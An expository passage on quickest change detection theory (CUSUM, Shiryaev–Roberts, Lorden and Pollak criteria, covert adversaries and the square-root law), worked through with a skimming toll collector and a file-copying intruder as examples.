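If $p_t = 1$ for every record and the city knows the weights, this is Shiryaev's criterion.

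Now suppose $p_t$ is still 1 but the thief chooses the weights. A ratio of two weighted sums can't exceed the largest individual ratio, because if $a_t \le C\,b_t$ for every $t$, then $\sum w_t a_t \le C\sum w_t b_t$. So the thief can do no better than to put all the weight on the date with the longest conditional delay, and the maximum of $J(T)$ is Pollak's criterion.

If the thief also chooses $p_t$, the same argument applies to the records within each date. The thief puts all the probability on the records with the longest expected delay, and the maximum expected delay is Lorden's criterion.

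Each step gives the thief more freedom, so $J_S \le J_P \le J_L$. Critics have used this ordering to argue that Lorden's criterion is overly pessimistic. Moustakides replies that the comparison is misleading, because the two smaller values hold only if the time of the change does not depend on the record. This reply is even stronger when an agent deliberately uses the record to choose when to change.

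Moustakides warns that anyone who evaluates a monitor by simulating changes at arbitrary dates has set $p_t = 1$, perhaps without noticing, and that the results will favour detection tests designed for that case. If the city ran a trial with thefts on random dates, it would learn too little about detecting a collector who keeps track of the takings.

### CUSUM is exactly optimal

Lorden showed that CUSUM is close to optimal under this criterion when $\gamma$ is large. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that it is exactly optimal for every $\gamma$. If the city sets CUSUM's threshold so that the average run length is $\gamma$, no rule with an average run length of at least $\gamma$ has a shorter worst-case delay.

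Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, proved the same result through a game. Yakir (1997), in *A Note on Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, describes a game in which nature looks at the past observations and picks the change time to make detection as hard as possible, and CUSUM is the statistician's minimax rule. Ritov's proof constructs a randomized strategy for choosing the change time, and CUSUM is the best reply to that strategy. Beibel (1996), in *A note on Ritov's Bayes approach to the minimax property*, extended the construction to Brownian motion.

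The inspector's bet shows what such a choice looks like. The argument here is a day-by-day version of one in Moustakides's 2008 paper. For Shiryaev–Roberts, the inspector added a dollar every morning. For CUSUM, the inspector starts with one dollar and lets each day's likelihood ratio multiply it. If the stake has fallen below a dollar by the evening, the inspector tops it up to one dollar. Let $a_k$ be the top-up on day $k$, with $a_0 = 1$ for the opening dollar. The stake after the top-up is then $e^{W_k}$, because

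$$e^{W_k} = \Lambda_k\,e^{W_{k-1}} + a_k ,$$

and $a_k$ is positive only on days when the CUSUM statistic is at zero.

Let $T$ be any stopping rule, with worst-case delay $L$. By the definition of $L$, a thief who starts after day $k$ expects to last at most $L$ days, whatever the record. If we multiply this inequality by $a_k$, average over honest records, and sum over all days before the alarm, one side becomes $L$ times the expected total of the top-ups.

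The other side takes one more step. The expected delay of a theft that starts after day $k$ is the sum, over days $j \ge k$, of the probability that the alarm has not come by day $j$. To turn a probability under theft into an average over honest records, multiply by the likelihood ratios of days $k+1$ to $j$. The top-up $a_k$ times those ratios is the amount to which that money has grown by day $j$, and all the top-ups together make up the stake $e^{W_j}$. So

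$$L \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_\infty\big[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} e^{W_k}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\infty\big[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} a_k\big]} .$$

For CUSUM the two sides are equal, because the top-ups come only when $W_k = 0$ and the expected delay from there is always $L$. It remains to show that no other rule with the required average run length makes the right side smaller. Days with a large stake add a lot to the numerator and nothing to the denominator. A rule therefore keeps the right side as small as possible by continuing while the stake is small and stopping once it is large, as CUSUM does. Proving this last step rigorously requires optimal stopping theory.

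The thief's strategy can also be described in terms of the top-ups. The thief begins only when the statistic is at zero, and is more likely to begin the further the stake fell below a dollar that day, that is, the more honest the latest takings made the collector look. Additional good days don't help the thief, because the reset has already discarded them.

### What a look at the statistic is worth

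A thief who starts with the statistic at $y$ has to lift it from $y$ to the threshold $h$. In the Brownian model, the waiting-time equation with the drift reversed gives the expected delay from any level:

$$\text{delay from } y = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(h - y + e^{-h} - e^{-y}\right).$$

For the 200-dollar thief ($\mu = 1$) and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the threshold is 8.52. The expected delay is 15.0 days if the thief starts at $y = 0$, 14.3 at $y = 1$, 12.8 at $y = 2$ and 9.0 at $y = 4$. Zero is the worst level for the city, but the curve is flat there, so starting at $y = 0.5$ shortens the expected delay by only about a fifth of a day.

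How much better does the thief who waits for zero do than one who starts at a random time? This is a calculation from the Brownian formulas. While the collector is honest, the statistic settles into a distribution that is roughly exponential with mean 1, whatever the value of $\mu$. For such a $y$, the average of $e^{-y}$ is one half. The average delay under random timing is therefore

$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(h - \tfrac32 + e^{-h}\right),$$

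which is shorter than the delay from zero by $1/\mu^2$. With $\mu = 1$ that is 14 days instead of 15. Seeing the statistic is worth one extra day, or 200 dollars on top of about 2,800.

The gain is small because a blind thief seldom starts at a bad moment. The statistic is above 4 only about 2% of the time. The gain is $1/\mu^2$ days, which doesn't depend on the threshold, so raising $\gamma$ doesn't increase it. To get it, the thief has to stay honest until the statistic reaches zero. From a random starting level, this takes $2/\mu^2$ days on average, twice as long as the gain.

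Moustakides and colleagues' exact figures for daily data allow a check. They computed the average delay for a change at the start and for a change in the distant future, after many false alarms and restarts, which corresponds to random timing. For $\gamma = 10{,}000$ the delays in days are:

| Theft per day | CUSUM, worst moment | CUSUM, random timing | Shiryaev–Roberts, worst moment | Shiryaev–Roberts, random timing |
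|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars ($\mu = 1$) | 14.8 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| 100 dollars ($\mu = 0.5$) | 48.6 | 45.5 | 52.3 | 44.9 |
| 20 dollars ($\mu = 0.1$) | 605 | 531 | 684 | 516 |

For the 200-dollar thief and CUSUM, the gap is half a day instead of a full day. With daily data, the statistic is exactly zero on about 53% of honest days, so a thief who picks a day at random often picks the worst moment for the detector by luck. Timing matters more for small thefts. Good timing gains the 20-dollar thief about 74 days, worth nearly 1,500 dollars, although that thief may have to wait most of a year for the right moment.

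An agent who times the change well gains more against Shiryaev–Roberts than against CUSUM. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is lowest when monitoring begins, and afterwards the 1 added to it at each observation usually keeps it well above that level.

A collector can sometimes find the worst moment without doing any arithmetic. Both statistics start at zero and return to zero when the city restarts the test after a false alarm, so a collector whom an investigation has just cleared knows where the statistic stands without seeing any counts. This is also why Pollak's and Lorden's criteria give the same value for these two tests. The worst case is a change at the very start, when there is no record to look at.

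### Limiting the days on which a theft can start

The city can shorten the delay if it knows which days a theft could begin on. Moustakides (2008) studied the case where a change can happen only at certain random events that the monitor sees, such as earthquakes that might damage a building. The best test in this case is a modified CUSUM whose statistic resets to zero only at those events and can fall below zero between them.

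Suppose a collector can start stealing only when the city reassigns the routes, which happens at random about once in a working year of 250 days. For $\mu = 1$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, Moustakides's formulas give a worst-case delay of 7.4 days, about half of CUSUM's 15.0. There are only about 40 possible starting dates per false alarm, so an alarm requires evidence with odds of about 40 to 1, compared with about 5,000 to 1 for CUSUM. If reassignments happen once a week, the delay is 13.7 days, only a little shorter than CUSUM's.

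This test is risky against a strategic thief. Between reassignments the statistic falls without limit, like the plain sum. If a collector finds a way to start stealing on another day, the alarm may not sound until after the next reassignment resets the statistic, and the expected delay can approach 257 days. Ordinary CUSUM doesn't achieve the 7.4-day figure, but it also doesn't depend on the city being right about the dates.

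### A thief who cannot see the takings

Pollak's thief knows the test but not the data, and a test could in principle exploit that ignorance. Figures from Moustakides and colleagues give a limit on the possible gain. A test's delay for its worst date is at least as long as any weighted average of its delays over all dates. Shiryaev–Roberts minimizes one such average, and for $\mu = 1$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$ the minimum is 14.17 days. So no test can hold Pollak's thief below 14.17 days, while CUSUM holds even Lorden's thief, who sees everything, to 14.83. Guarding against Lorden's thief instead of Pollak's therefore adds at most two thirds of a day to the delay. For the 20-dollar thief, it adds at most 89 days, or about 1,800 dollars.

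The best test for Pollak's criterion has been much harder to find than the best test for Lorden's. Pollak proposed a Shiryaev–Roberts test that starts from a random value. The city draws this value from the distribution the statistic settles into when there has been no change and no alarm. The expected delay is then the same whichever date the thief chooses, and the test comes arbitrarily close to the optimum as $\gamma$ grows. Yakir published a proof that the test is exactly optimal for a slightly altered criterion, but *Comments on "A note on optimal detection of a change in distribution"* pointed out an error in the proof.

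Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, solves the problem for every finite $\gamma$. Tajer describes a stopping rule by its survival process. For each possible record of $n$ days, $y_n$ is the probability that the monitor, which may toss coins, has not yet raised the alarm. The numbers start at 1 and never rise, and any process with those properties corresponds to some stopping rule. The average run length is a plain sum,

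$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[T] = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\infty[y_n],$$

and the average delay for a theft that starts after day $\nu$ is a ratio of two such expressions:

$$\frac{\sum_{n\ge\nu}\mathbb{E}_\nu[y_n]}{\mathbb{E}_\infty[y_\nu]} .$$

Only the ratio prevents the whole problem from being a linear program, a standard kind of optimization with efficient solution methods. Tajer removes this obstacle by fixing a delay $r$ and requiring every ratio to be at most $r$. Multiplying out the denominators makes each requirement linear. The frontier $\Gamma(r)$ is the longest average run length that any rule can reach under these requirements, and it never falls as $r$ rises. The smallest $r$ with $\Gamma(r) \ge \gamma$ is the best possible value of Pollak's criterion. This value lies between 1 and $\gamma$. The upper bound holds because a monitor that ignores the data and raises the alarm each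 day with probability $1/\gamma$ has an average run length of $\gamma$ and a delay of $\gamma$ for every change date.

One can approximate the optimum by cutting the problem off after $N$ days and searching over $r$. Tajer proves that the result approaches the optimum from above as $N$ grows, but the guaranteed convergence is fairly slow. For $\mu = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 5$, the proven bound guarantees an error below 0.01 only with a cutoff of at least 1,376 days.

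The best rules for the cut-off problem also have a simple form. They update

$$M_n = \omega_n + \Lambda_n M_{n-1}$$

and raise the alarm when $M_n$ passes a limit that may change from day to day, with special handling of ties. In betting terms, the inspector adds $\omega_n$ dollars on day $n$. If the amounts and the limit are constant, this is Shiryaev–Roberts. CUSUM obeys the same recursion, but its top-ups depend on the record. The difference matches the two thieves: Pollak's fixes the date in advance, so the inspector can fix the payments in advance, while Lorden's reacts to the record, so the payments must react too. Tajer's solution puts money only on dates for which the delay equals the maximum $r$, and these are the dates that a thief would choose.

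In one small example, the best rule beats every Shiryaev–Roberts test with a constant threshold. Each day is either short or normal. A day is short with probability 1/4 if the collector is honest and 1/2 if the collector steals. For $\gamma$ between 1 and 4, Tajer proves that the optimal delay is

$$\frac{3\gamma}{\gamma+2},$$

while the constant-threshold tests can't get below 2, however the city chooses their starting value. At $\gamma = 2$ the optimum is 1.5 days. The rule that achieves it raises the alarm on every short day and, on a normal day, with probability 1/3. An honest collector then faces an alarm with probability $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac12$ each day, and a thief with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac23$.

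The constant-threshold tests fail here because they don't include that coin toss. On a run of normal days, their statistic moves towards 2. With a threshold below 2, the alarm would come by some fixed day even if no day were ever short. Such a rule is infinitely bad under Pollak's criterion because the city would be unprotected after that day. With a threshold of 2 or more, the alarm never comes before the first short day, and with a thief at work that day takes two days on average to arrive.

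An average run length of 2 days is useless to a city, and the advantage is smaller in more realistic cases. In Tajer's numerical results for a normal mean shift with $\gamma = 10$, the new rules beat the best Shiryaev–Roberts test with a tuned starting value by at most about 2% when the change is weak and by almost nothing when it is strong. The gain is probably even smaller at the run lengths of thousands of days that a city would want.

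### Where the guarantee stops

CUSUM is optimal against a thief who chooses only when to start stealing. After that, the data must follow the distribution $f_1$ for which the city built the test, and the thief must keep stealing until the alarm. The theorem does not cover a thief who takes a different amount or stops after a week.

Moustakides's model also restricts the choice of moment by requiring the agent to decide to change before the first observation under the new law. A collector who counts the day's coins before deciding whether to start stealing that day has information that Lorden's thief doesn't.

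The theorem also assumes that every day of delay counts equally. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016), which extends the optimality result to continuous processes with jumps, notes that this linear penalty is essential.

The paper gives finance as an example, where the cost of an undetected change may grow exponentially. If the cost grows too fast relative to the evidence, CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best test, although a simple adaptation of it is optimal for exponential costs. *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time* (Moustakides, 2004) instead replaces the delay with the accumulated KL divergence, which measures evidence rather than time, and proves CUSUM optimal under this criterion for a broad class of continuous processes.

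Neither version covers an agent who waits for the most valuable moment. Suppose an intruder copies a company's files, and each day this affects network traffic as much as the 200-dollar thief affects the takings. A day's files are worth 1 unit in ordinary times and 5 units in the month before a merger. If the intruder waits for the statistic to reach zero and starts in an ordinary month, the expected haul is about 15 units. If he ignores the statistic and starts when the valuable month begins, the expected haul is about 45 units if the statistic is at 4 and about 75 if it is at zero. CUSUM still limits the expected delay to 15 days in every case, but a company that knew about the merger would do better to lower its threshold for that month and raise it for the rest of the year.

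## Choosing the size of the change

A thief who can choose when to start stealing can usually also choose how much to take. A collector who knows the city's $\gamma$ can take so little each day that the alarm comes hardly sooner than a false alarm would. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley call such an agent a covert adversary. They worked out the Brownian case in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* and extended the results to discrete observations in 2026. Their agent picks a shift $\mu$, which may depend on $\gamma$, and keeps it until the alarm.

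### The idea's origin in covert communication

The idea comes from research on radio signals that an eavesdropper can't notice. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) studies a sender, a receiver and a warden who listens for any sign of a transmission. The sender has to transmit so faintly that the signal passes for noise, because the warden could otherwise detect even an encrypted message.

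Suppose the noise at the warden's receiver is normal with variance $\sigma_w^2$. A signal of power $P$ raises the variance to $\sigma_w^2 + P$. For small $P$, the KL divergence between noise and noise-plus-signal is about $P^2/4\sigma_w^4$ per symbol, so the total over $n$ symbols is about $nP^2/4\sigma_w^4$. If the sender lowers $P$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, this total stays constant however long the message is. The sender can then choose a constant of proportionality small enough to keep the sum of the warden's false-alarm and miss probabilities close to 1, the value the warden would get by tossing a coin.

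The number of bits that each symbol can carry is roughly proportional to $P$, so $n$ symbols carry about $\sqrt n$ bits. A transmission 100 times as long carries only ten times as many bits. Bash and colleagues proved that if a sender tries to beat this square-root law, then as $n$ grows, either the warden detects the signal almost surely or the receiver can't decode it reliably.

The same arithmetic applies across machines instead of across time. In *Fundamental Scaling Laws of Covert DDoS Attacks*, Amir, Nain and colleagues (2021) studied attackers who flood a target with traffic from hijacked home networks. They found that the traffic an attacker can generate covertly grows with the square root of the number of homes, and checked this against data from thousands of home routers.

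The warden in the 2012 paper collects the whole batch of symbols and then decides once. *LPD Communication* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces this warden with one who runs a Shewhart, CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts test as the signal arrives and doesn't know when the transmission might start. In *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (Lo and Bloch, 2026), the party looking for the change has to hide instead. The model with a sequential warden extends easily to agents who want to steal or do damage rather than send messages.

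### Three regimes

A monitor can watch for about $\gamma$ days before a false alarm is due, so $\gamma$ now plays the part of $n$. Setting the Brownian formula for CUSUM's average run length equal to $\gamma$ determines the threshold $h$:

$$e^h - h - 1 = \frac{\gamma\mu^2}{2}.$$

The left side rises steadily from zero as $h$ does. Dividing the formula for the delay by the one for the average run length gives

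$$\frac{\text{delay}}{\gamma} = \frac{e^{-h}+h-1}{e^{h}-h-1}.$$

So the fraction of $\gamma$ that the thief lasts depends only on $\gamma\mu^2$. Half of this, $\gamma\mu^2/2$, is the evidence that $\gamma$ days of theft would produce.

Take first an agent who shrinks $\mu$ slowly, or not at all, so that $\gamma\mu^2$ tends to infinity. The threshold then grows too, $e^h$ swamps the other terms, and $h$ is close to $\log(\gamma\mu^2/2)$. The delay is approximately

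$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\log(\gamma\mu^2).$$

If $\mu$ stays fixed, this is Lorden's $\log\gamma$ law again. The approximation is accurate only when $\gamma$ is very large. For the 20-dollar thief ($\mu = 0.1$) and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, it gives 921 days, while the exact formulas give 605.

If the agent shrinks $\mu$ roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt\gamma$, then $\gamma\mu^2$ stays near a constant. The threshold also approaches a constant, and the delay is a fixed fraction of $\gamma$. For $\mu = 1/\sqrt\gamma$, the threshold is about 0.86 and the delay is $0.5636\,\gamma$.

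If $\mu$ shrinks faster still, $\gamma\mu^2$ and the threshold $h$ both tend to zero. For small $h$, the numerator of the ratio is about $h^2/2 - h^3/6$ and the denominator about $h^2/2 + h^3/6$, so the ratio tends to 1 and the delay approaches $\gamma$. Since $h$ is then close to $\mu\sqrt\gamma$, the delay is roughly $\gamma\left(1 - \tfrac23\mu\sqrt\gamma\right)$.

No thief can push the optimal delay above $\gamma$, because the city could always investigate at random instead. So when the delay is close to $\gamma$, counting the coins is barely better than investigating at random. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley call a change covert if the best possible delay grows in proportion to $\gamma$, which happens whenever $\mu\sqrt\gamma$ tends to a finite limit, zero included. Lorden's law can't be used to estimate the delay for such changes. For a thief who takes 2 dollars a day, it predicts a delay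 of about 184,000 days at $\gamma = 10{,}000$, 18 times the delay from random investigations.

### From Brownian motion to daily counts

A city that counts coins once a day doesn't see a continuous path, and no exact formulas of this kind exist for daily data in general. Ramtin and colleagues show that the Brownian ones become exact in the limit if one replaces $\mu^2/2$ by the appropriate KL divergence:

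$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^h-h-1}{D(f_0\|f_1)}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{e^{-h}+h-1}{D(f_1\|f_0)} .$$

The divisors are the sizes of the sum's daily drift before and after the change. Statisticians had used both formulas as approximations since the 1970s.

The proof splits CUSUM's path into rounds. Each round starts at zero and ends when the running sum either drops below zero, which resets it, or reaches $h$, which raises the alarm. The average time to an alarm equals the average length of a round divided by the probability that a round ends in an alarm. With the lower boundary at exactly zero and no overshoot, this length and probability would both be zero, so the proof moves the boundary down to $-a$ and lets $a$ shrink to zero at the end.

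Let $p$ be the probability that a round ends in an alarm when the collector is honest. The inspector's one-dollar bet is fair, so its average value at the end of a round is still one dollar:

$$p\,e^{h} + (1-p)\,e^{-a} = 1 .$$

This gives $p = (1-e^{-a})/(e^h - e^{-a})$. By Wald's identity, the average length of a round is $\big[(1-p)a - ph\big]/D(f_0\|f_1)$. Dividing by $p$ and letting $a$ go to zero leaves $(e^h - 1 - h)/D(f_0\|f_1)$, as required. The same steps under theft give the delay.

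The analysis so far assumes that the sum lands exactly on a boundary. With daily data the sum overshoots, and for a change of fixed size the overshoot doesn't vanish as $\gamma$ grows. A covert agent makes the overshoot negligible by choosing a smaller change, which makes the sum move in smaller steps. The overshoot can't exceed the last day's log-likelihood ratio, which for a normal shift has a standard deviation of $\mu$. If we know only that one day's ratio passed some positive level, the average excess is at most about $0.8\mu$. For the 2-dollar thief this bound is 0.008, compared with a threshold of 0.86.

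Ramtin and colleagues need this average excess to vanish at every level at once, and checking that takes up much of their paper. It would follow immediately if $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$ tended to 1 uniformly over all $x$, but for normal data it doesn't, because a sufficiently extreme day always has a large ratio. They therefore prove the weaker condition separately for normal and exponential data.

In practice the convergence is quick. The Brownian delay is about 1% longer than Moustakides and colleagues' exact daily figures for thefts of 200 and 100 dollars, and it matches their figure to the day for a theft of 20 dollars.

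The three regimes carry over with $\gamma D(f_0\|f_1)$ in place of $\gamma\mu^2/2$. If this product tends to infinity, the delay is about

$$\frac{\log\big(\gamma D(f_0\|f_1)\big)}{D(f_1\|f_0)} .$$

If the product tends to a positive constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of $\gamma$. If it tends to zero, the delay is about $\gamma\,D(f_0\|f_1)/D(f_1\|f_0)$. In both of the paper's examples, the two divergences become equal as the change shrinks, so the delay is about $\gamma$.

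The first example is a normal distribution whose mean moves from 0 to $\mu$ and whose variance rises from 1 to $1+\sigma^2$. Both divergences are then close to

$$\frac{\mu^2}{2} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4} .$$

The agent stays covert if $\mu\sqrt\gamma$ and $\sigma^2\sqrt\gamma$ both tend to finite limits. If the mean doesn't shift, $\sigma^2$ is the power of a hidden radio signal. This power has to shrink like $1/\sqrt\gamma$, just as the power of Bash and colleagues' sender had to shrink like $1/\sqrt n$.

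The formula also implies that a thief who takes small amounts adds little evidence by varying them. Suppose the collector tosses a coin each day and takes either 40 dollars or nothing, instead of a steady 20. The mean shift is still 0.1, and the coin toss adds 0.01 to the variance. The added variance contributes $0.01^2/4$, or 0.000025, to the evidence each day, compared with 0.005 from the shift in the mean.

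The second example is exponential data, which are often used to model waiting times. Suppose an intruder's file requests raise the rate of traffic on a company's server by a fraction $\varepsilon$, which slightly shortens the gaps between requests. Both divergences are about $\varepsilon^2/2$, so $\varepsilon$ plays the same role here as $\mu$ does in the coin example. If the company accepts one false alarm per 10,000 requests, an intruder who adds 1% to the traffic goes undetected for about 5,600 requests, of which about 56 are the intruder's own.

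### How much a covert thief can take

A long delay benefits a thief only if he steals something during it. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley define the damage as $\mu$ times the delay, which for the collector is the total amount stolen, in units of 200 dollars. The table gives the exact Brownian figures for $\gamma = 10{,}000$ days. Its evidence column shows $e^h$. When the alarm comes, the takings since the last reset are $e^h$ times as probable under theft as under honesty.

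| Theft per day | $\mu$ | $\gamma\mu^2$ | Evidence at the alarm | Delay (days) | Damage ($\mu\times$ delay) | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars | 1 | 10,000 | 5,010 to 1 | 15 | 15 | 3,000 dollars |
| 20 dollars | 0.1 | 100 | 55 to 1 | 605 | 61 | 12,100 dollars |
| 6 dollars | 0.03 | 9 | 7.5 to 1 | 2,556 | 77 | 15,300 dollars |
| 2 dollars | 0.01 | 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 5,636 | 56 | 11,300 dollars |
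| 20 cents | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.1 to 1 | 9,365 | 9 | 1,900 dollars |

The damage rises and then falls as the agent reduces the size of the change, $\mu$. If $\mu = \gamma^{-\delta}$, the damage is of order $\gamma^{\delta}\log\gamma$ for $\delta$ below one half, $\sqrt\gamma$ at one half, and $\gamma^{1-\delta}$ above it. The agent therefore does the most damage, of order $\sqrt\gamma$, when $\mu$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt\gamma$.

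One can also find the exact maximum. Setting the derivative of the damage to zero gives $3 - h = (2h+3)e^{-h}$, whose positive solution is $h \approx 2.15$. The best shift is then about $3.3/\sqrt\gamma$, the delay is $0.23\,\gamma$, and the damage is $0.77\sqrt\gamma$. For $\gamma = 10{,}000$ the collector should take about 6.60 dollars a day. The theft then lasts a little over nine working years and brings in about 15,400 dollars. (The factor of 3.3 explains a pattern in the paper's plots, where the most damaging $\delta$ lies below one half for every finite $\gamma$ and creeps up towards it.)

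This thief can do well with only a rough estimate of $\gamma$. The curve is flat near the top, so any amount between 4 and 10 dollars a day brings in at least 94% of the maximum. A thief who picks the best amount for a value of $\gamma$ that is ten times too high or too low still gets about three quarters of the maximum. These figures assume a patient thief, because a dollar stolen in the ninth year adds as much to the damage as one stolen in the first week. A thief who would rather have the money sooner will take more per day.

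Because the loss grows with the square root of $\gamma$ when the thief adapts, avoiding false alarms becomes more expensive for the city. Suppose the city raises $\gamma$ from 100 days to 10,000. Against a thief who always takes 200 dollars a day, the expected loss rises from 1,200 dollars to 3,000. Against a thief who adapts to $\gamma$, it rises from about 1,500 dollars to 15,400. The usual advice that a monitor can make false alarms much rarer with almost no extra loss holds only if the agent doesn't react.

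A better test could not avoid this if the thief also times the start well. CUSUM is optimal for each $\mu$, so a thief who takes $3.3/\sqrt\gamma$ a day and starts at the worst moment can do damage of at least $0.77\sqrt\gamma$ under any rule with the required average run length.

Other tests can let the thief take far more. Under Shewhart's rule with $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the thief does best by stealing about 54 dollars a day. The theft lasts more than 3,500 days and brings in about 192,000 dollars, over twelve times the maximum under CUSUM. Raising $\gamma$ from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the thief's best total by about 65 under Shewhart's rule and by 10 under CUSUM. Similarly, Huang, Wang and Poor (2021) found in *On Covert Communication Against Sequential Change-Point Detection* that a sender of hidden radio messages gets more past a warden who uses Shewhart's rule, or a moving average of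 recent signals, than past one who uses CUSUM.

The model also assumes that the alarm ends the theft, which is hard to believe for the smallest thefts. When the alarm comes for the 2-dollar thief, the evidence is only 2.4 to 1, which is too weak to justify firing anyone. The alarm can only prompt an investigation that uses evidence other than the daily totals, such as marked coins or a hidden camera. If the investigation finds the thief only one time in five, and the city otherwise clears the collector and restarts the test, the expected total stolen is five times as large.

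### When harm and evidence grow at different rates

The $\sqrt\gamma$ result depends on harm being proportional to $\mu$ while evidence is proportional to $\mu^2$, so that harm per day grows like the square root of the divergence. Ramtin and colleagues generalize this to harm per day of $D(f_0\|f_1)^\rho$, for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. They assume that the overshoot vanishes, as before, and that the ratio of the two divergences tends to a positive constant. The largest possible damage is then of order $\gamma^{1-\rho}$, and the agent achieves this order by keeping $\gamma D(f_0\|f_1)$ near a positive constant.

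To see why, take the two divergences as equal and write $y = \gamma D(f_0\|f_1)$. Let $G(y)$ stand for $e^{-h}+h-1$ at the threshold where $e^h - h - 1 = y$. The delay is $\gamma\,G(y)/y$ and the harm per day is $(y/\gamma)^\rho$, so

$$\text{damage} = \gamma^{1-\rho}\;\frac{G(y)}{y^{1-\rho}} .$$

The second factor doesn't involve $\gamma$. For small $y$, $G(y)$ is close to $y$, so the factor behaves like $y^\rho$ and tends to zero. For large $y$, $G(y)$ grows only like $\log y$, so the factor tends to zero again. The factor peaks somewhere in between, and the agent aims for that peak.

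Setting $\rho = \tfrac12$ gives the collector's case. A smaller $\rho$ describes harm that depends less on the size of the change. For example, a spy inside a company may do most of the harm just by being there, and copying twice as many files may add little. If the harm per day is proportional to $\sqrt\mu$, then $\rho = \tfrac14$ and the damage can reach the order of $\gamma^{3/4}$. Someone who overloads a cable causes heating proportional to the square of the extra current. This is the boundary case $\rho = 1$, which the theorem excludes. The table shows all three cases for $\gamma = 10{,}000$.

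| Shift $\mu$ | Harm per day $\mu^2$ ($\rho = 1$) | Harm per day $\mu$ ($\rho = \tfrac12$) | Harm per day $\sqrt\mu$ ($\rho = \tfrac14$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 191 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 56 | 564 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 9 | 296 |

If harm grows as fast as evidence, the agent does the most damage with a large, obvious change, and for a change of fixed size the total damage grows only like $\log\gamma$. The spy does best with a much smaller change than the thief would choose, and does far more damage. To use the theorem, a monitor must first work out how harm depends on the numbers it is watching. Detection theory can't supply that relationship, which depends on the coins, files or cables themselves.

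Some harm may be undetectable from those numbers. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, proved the square-root law for a wide class of channels, provided that the output distribution when the sender is silent is not a mixture of the distributions that the other symbols produce. Otherwise, the sender can choose symbols at random in the right proportions, and the warden sees exactly the distribution that silence would produce. The divergence is then zero at any rate of transmission. A collector can't achieve this by skimming alone, because every theft lowers the average takings, but an intruder can do so by replacing ordinary requests with harmful ones of the same size and frequency. Alarms then occur only by chance, after $\gamma$ observations on average, so the expected damage is $\gamma$ times the harm the intruder does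 per observation.

### The monitor's advantage in these figures

The delays above assume that the city knows $\mu$, which favors the city. The log-likelihood ratios and the threshold both depend on $\mu$, so each row of the table of thefts describes a different test. A real city would have to pick one test and keep it while the thief chose how much to steal.

Suppose the city picks the test designed for a 200-dollar thief, with $h = 8.52$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$. If the thief takes only 20 dollars a day, the statistic still drifts downward, by 0.4 a day instead of 0.5, and the alarm sounds only when random fluctuations carry the statistic to the threshold. The Brownian waiting-time equation gives an expected delay of about 2,800 days, compared with 605 for the test designed for a 20-dollar thief. The thief does best against this city by taking about 16 dollars a day. The theft then lasts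 about 3,600 days and brings in nearly 58,000 dollars, almost four times the most that anyone could take from a city that knew the daily amount.

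## Detecting a change of unknown form when some data are falsified

The 16-dollar thief does so well because a test built for 200-dollar thefts counts most of that thief's days as evidence of honesty. Suppose the city builds its CUSUM for a shift of $\delta$, while the actual thefts shift the mean by $\theta$. On a day of theft, the log-likelihood ratio $\delta X - \delta^2/2$ then averages

$$\delta\theta - \frac{\delta^2}{2} = \delta\left(\theta - \frac{\delta}{2}\right),$$

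which is negative whenever the true shift is less than half the assumed one. For the test built for 200-dollar thefts, that means any theft below 100 dollars a day.

Wu and Yang (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models*, give the general rule. If the data after the change follow a law $g$ instead of the assumed $f_1$, the drift is

$$D(g\|f_0) - D(g\|f_1),$$

so it is positive only if the true law is closer to the assumed theft than to honesty. With a positive drift, the delay is at most about $\log\gamma$ divided by that drift. In one of their examples, the correlation between two measurements rises from 0 to 0.5 while the test assumes 0.3, and the mistake lengthens the delay by about a quarter.

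For a negative drift, Wu and Yang conclude that CUSUM's average delay is infinite. That would be true of a sum that starts on one fixed day and never resets. CUSUM does reset, so its delay is finite. For large $\gamma$, the Brownian waiting-time equation gives a delay of order

$$\gamma^{\,1-2\theta/\delta} \qquad (\theta < \delta/2).$$

If the thief takes a tenth of the assumed amount, the exponent is 0.8. As the thefts shrink, the exponent approaches 1 and the delay becomes comparable to the average run length. The limit on false alarms still holds, as it does for any wrong $f_1$.

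### Fitting the theft as the data arrive

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates both the size of the theft and its starting day. For every possible starting day, the monitor finds the daily theft that makes the takings since then most probable and computes the likelihood ratio for that amount. It raises the alarm when the largest of these ratios reaches a threshold. For a shift in a normal mean, the best-fitting size is the average shortfall. If the last $m$ shortfalls add up to $s$, the log-likelihood ratio is $s^2/2m$. In the earlier eight-day example, the last four shortfalls add up to 5.1, which gives the largest log-likelihood ratio, 3.25. The test therefore estimates a theft of 255 dollars a day from day 5.

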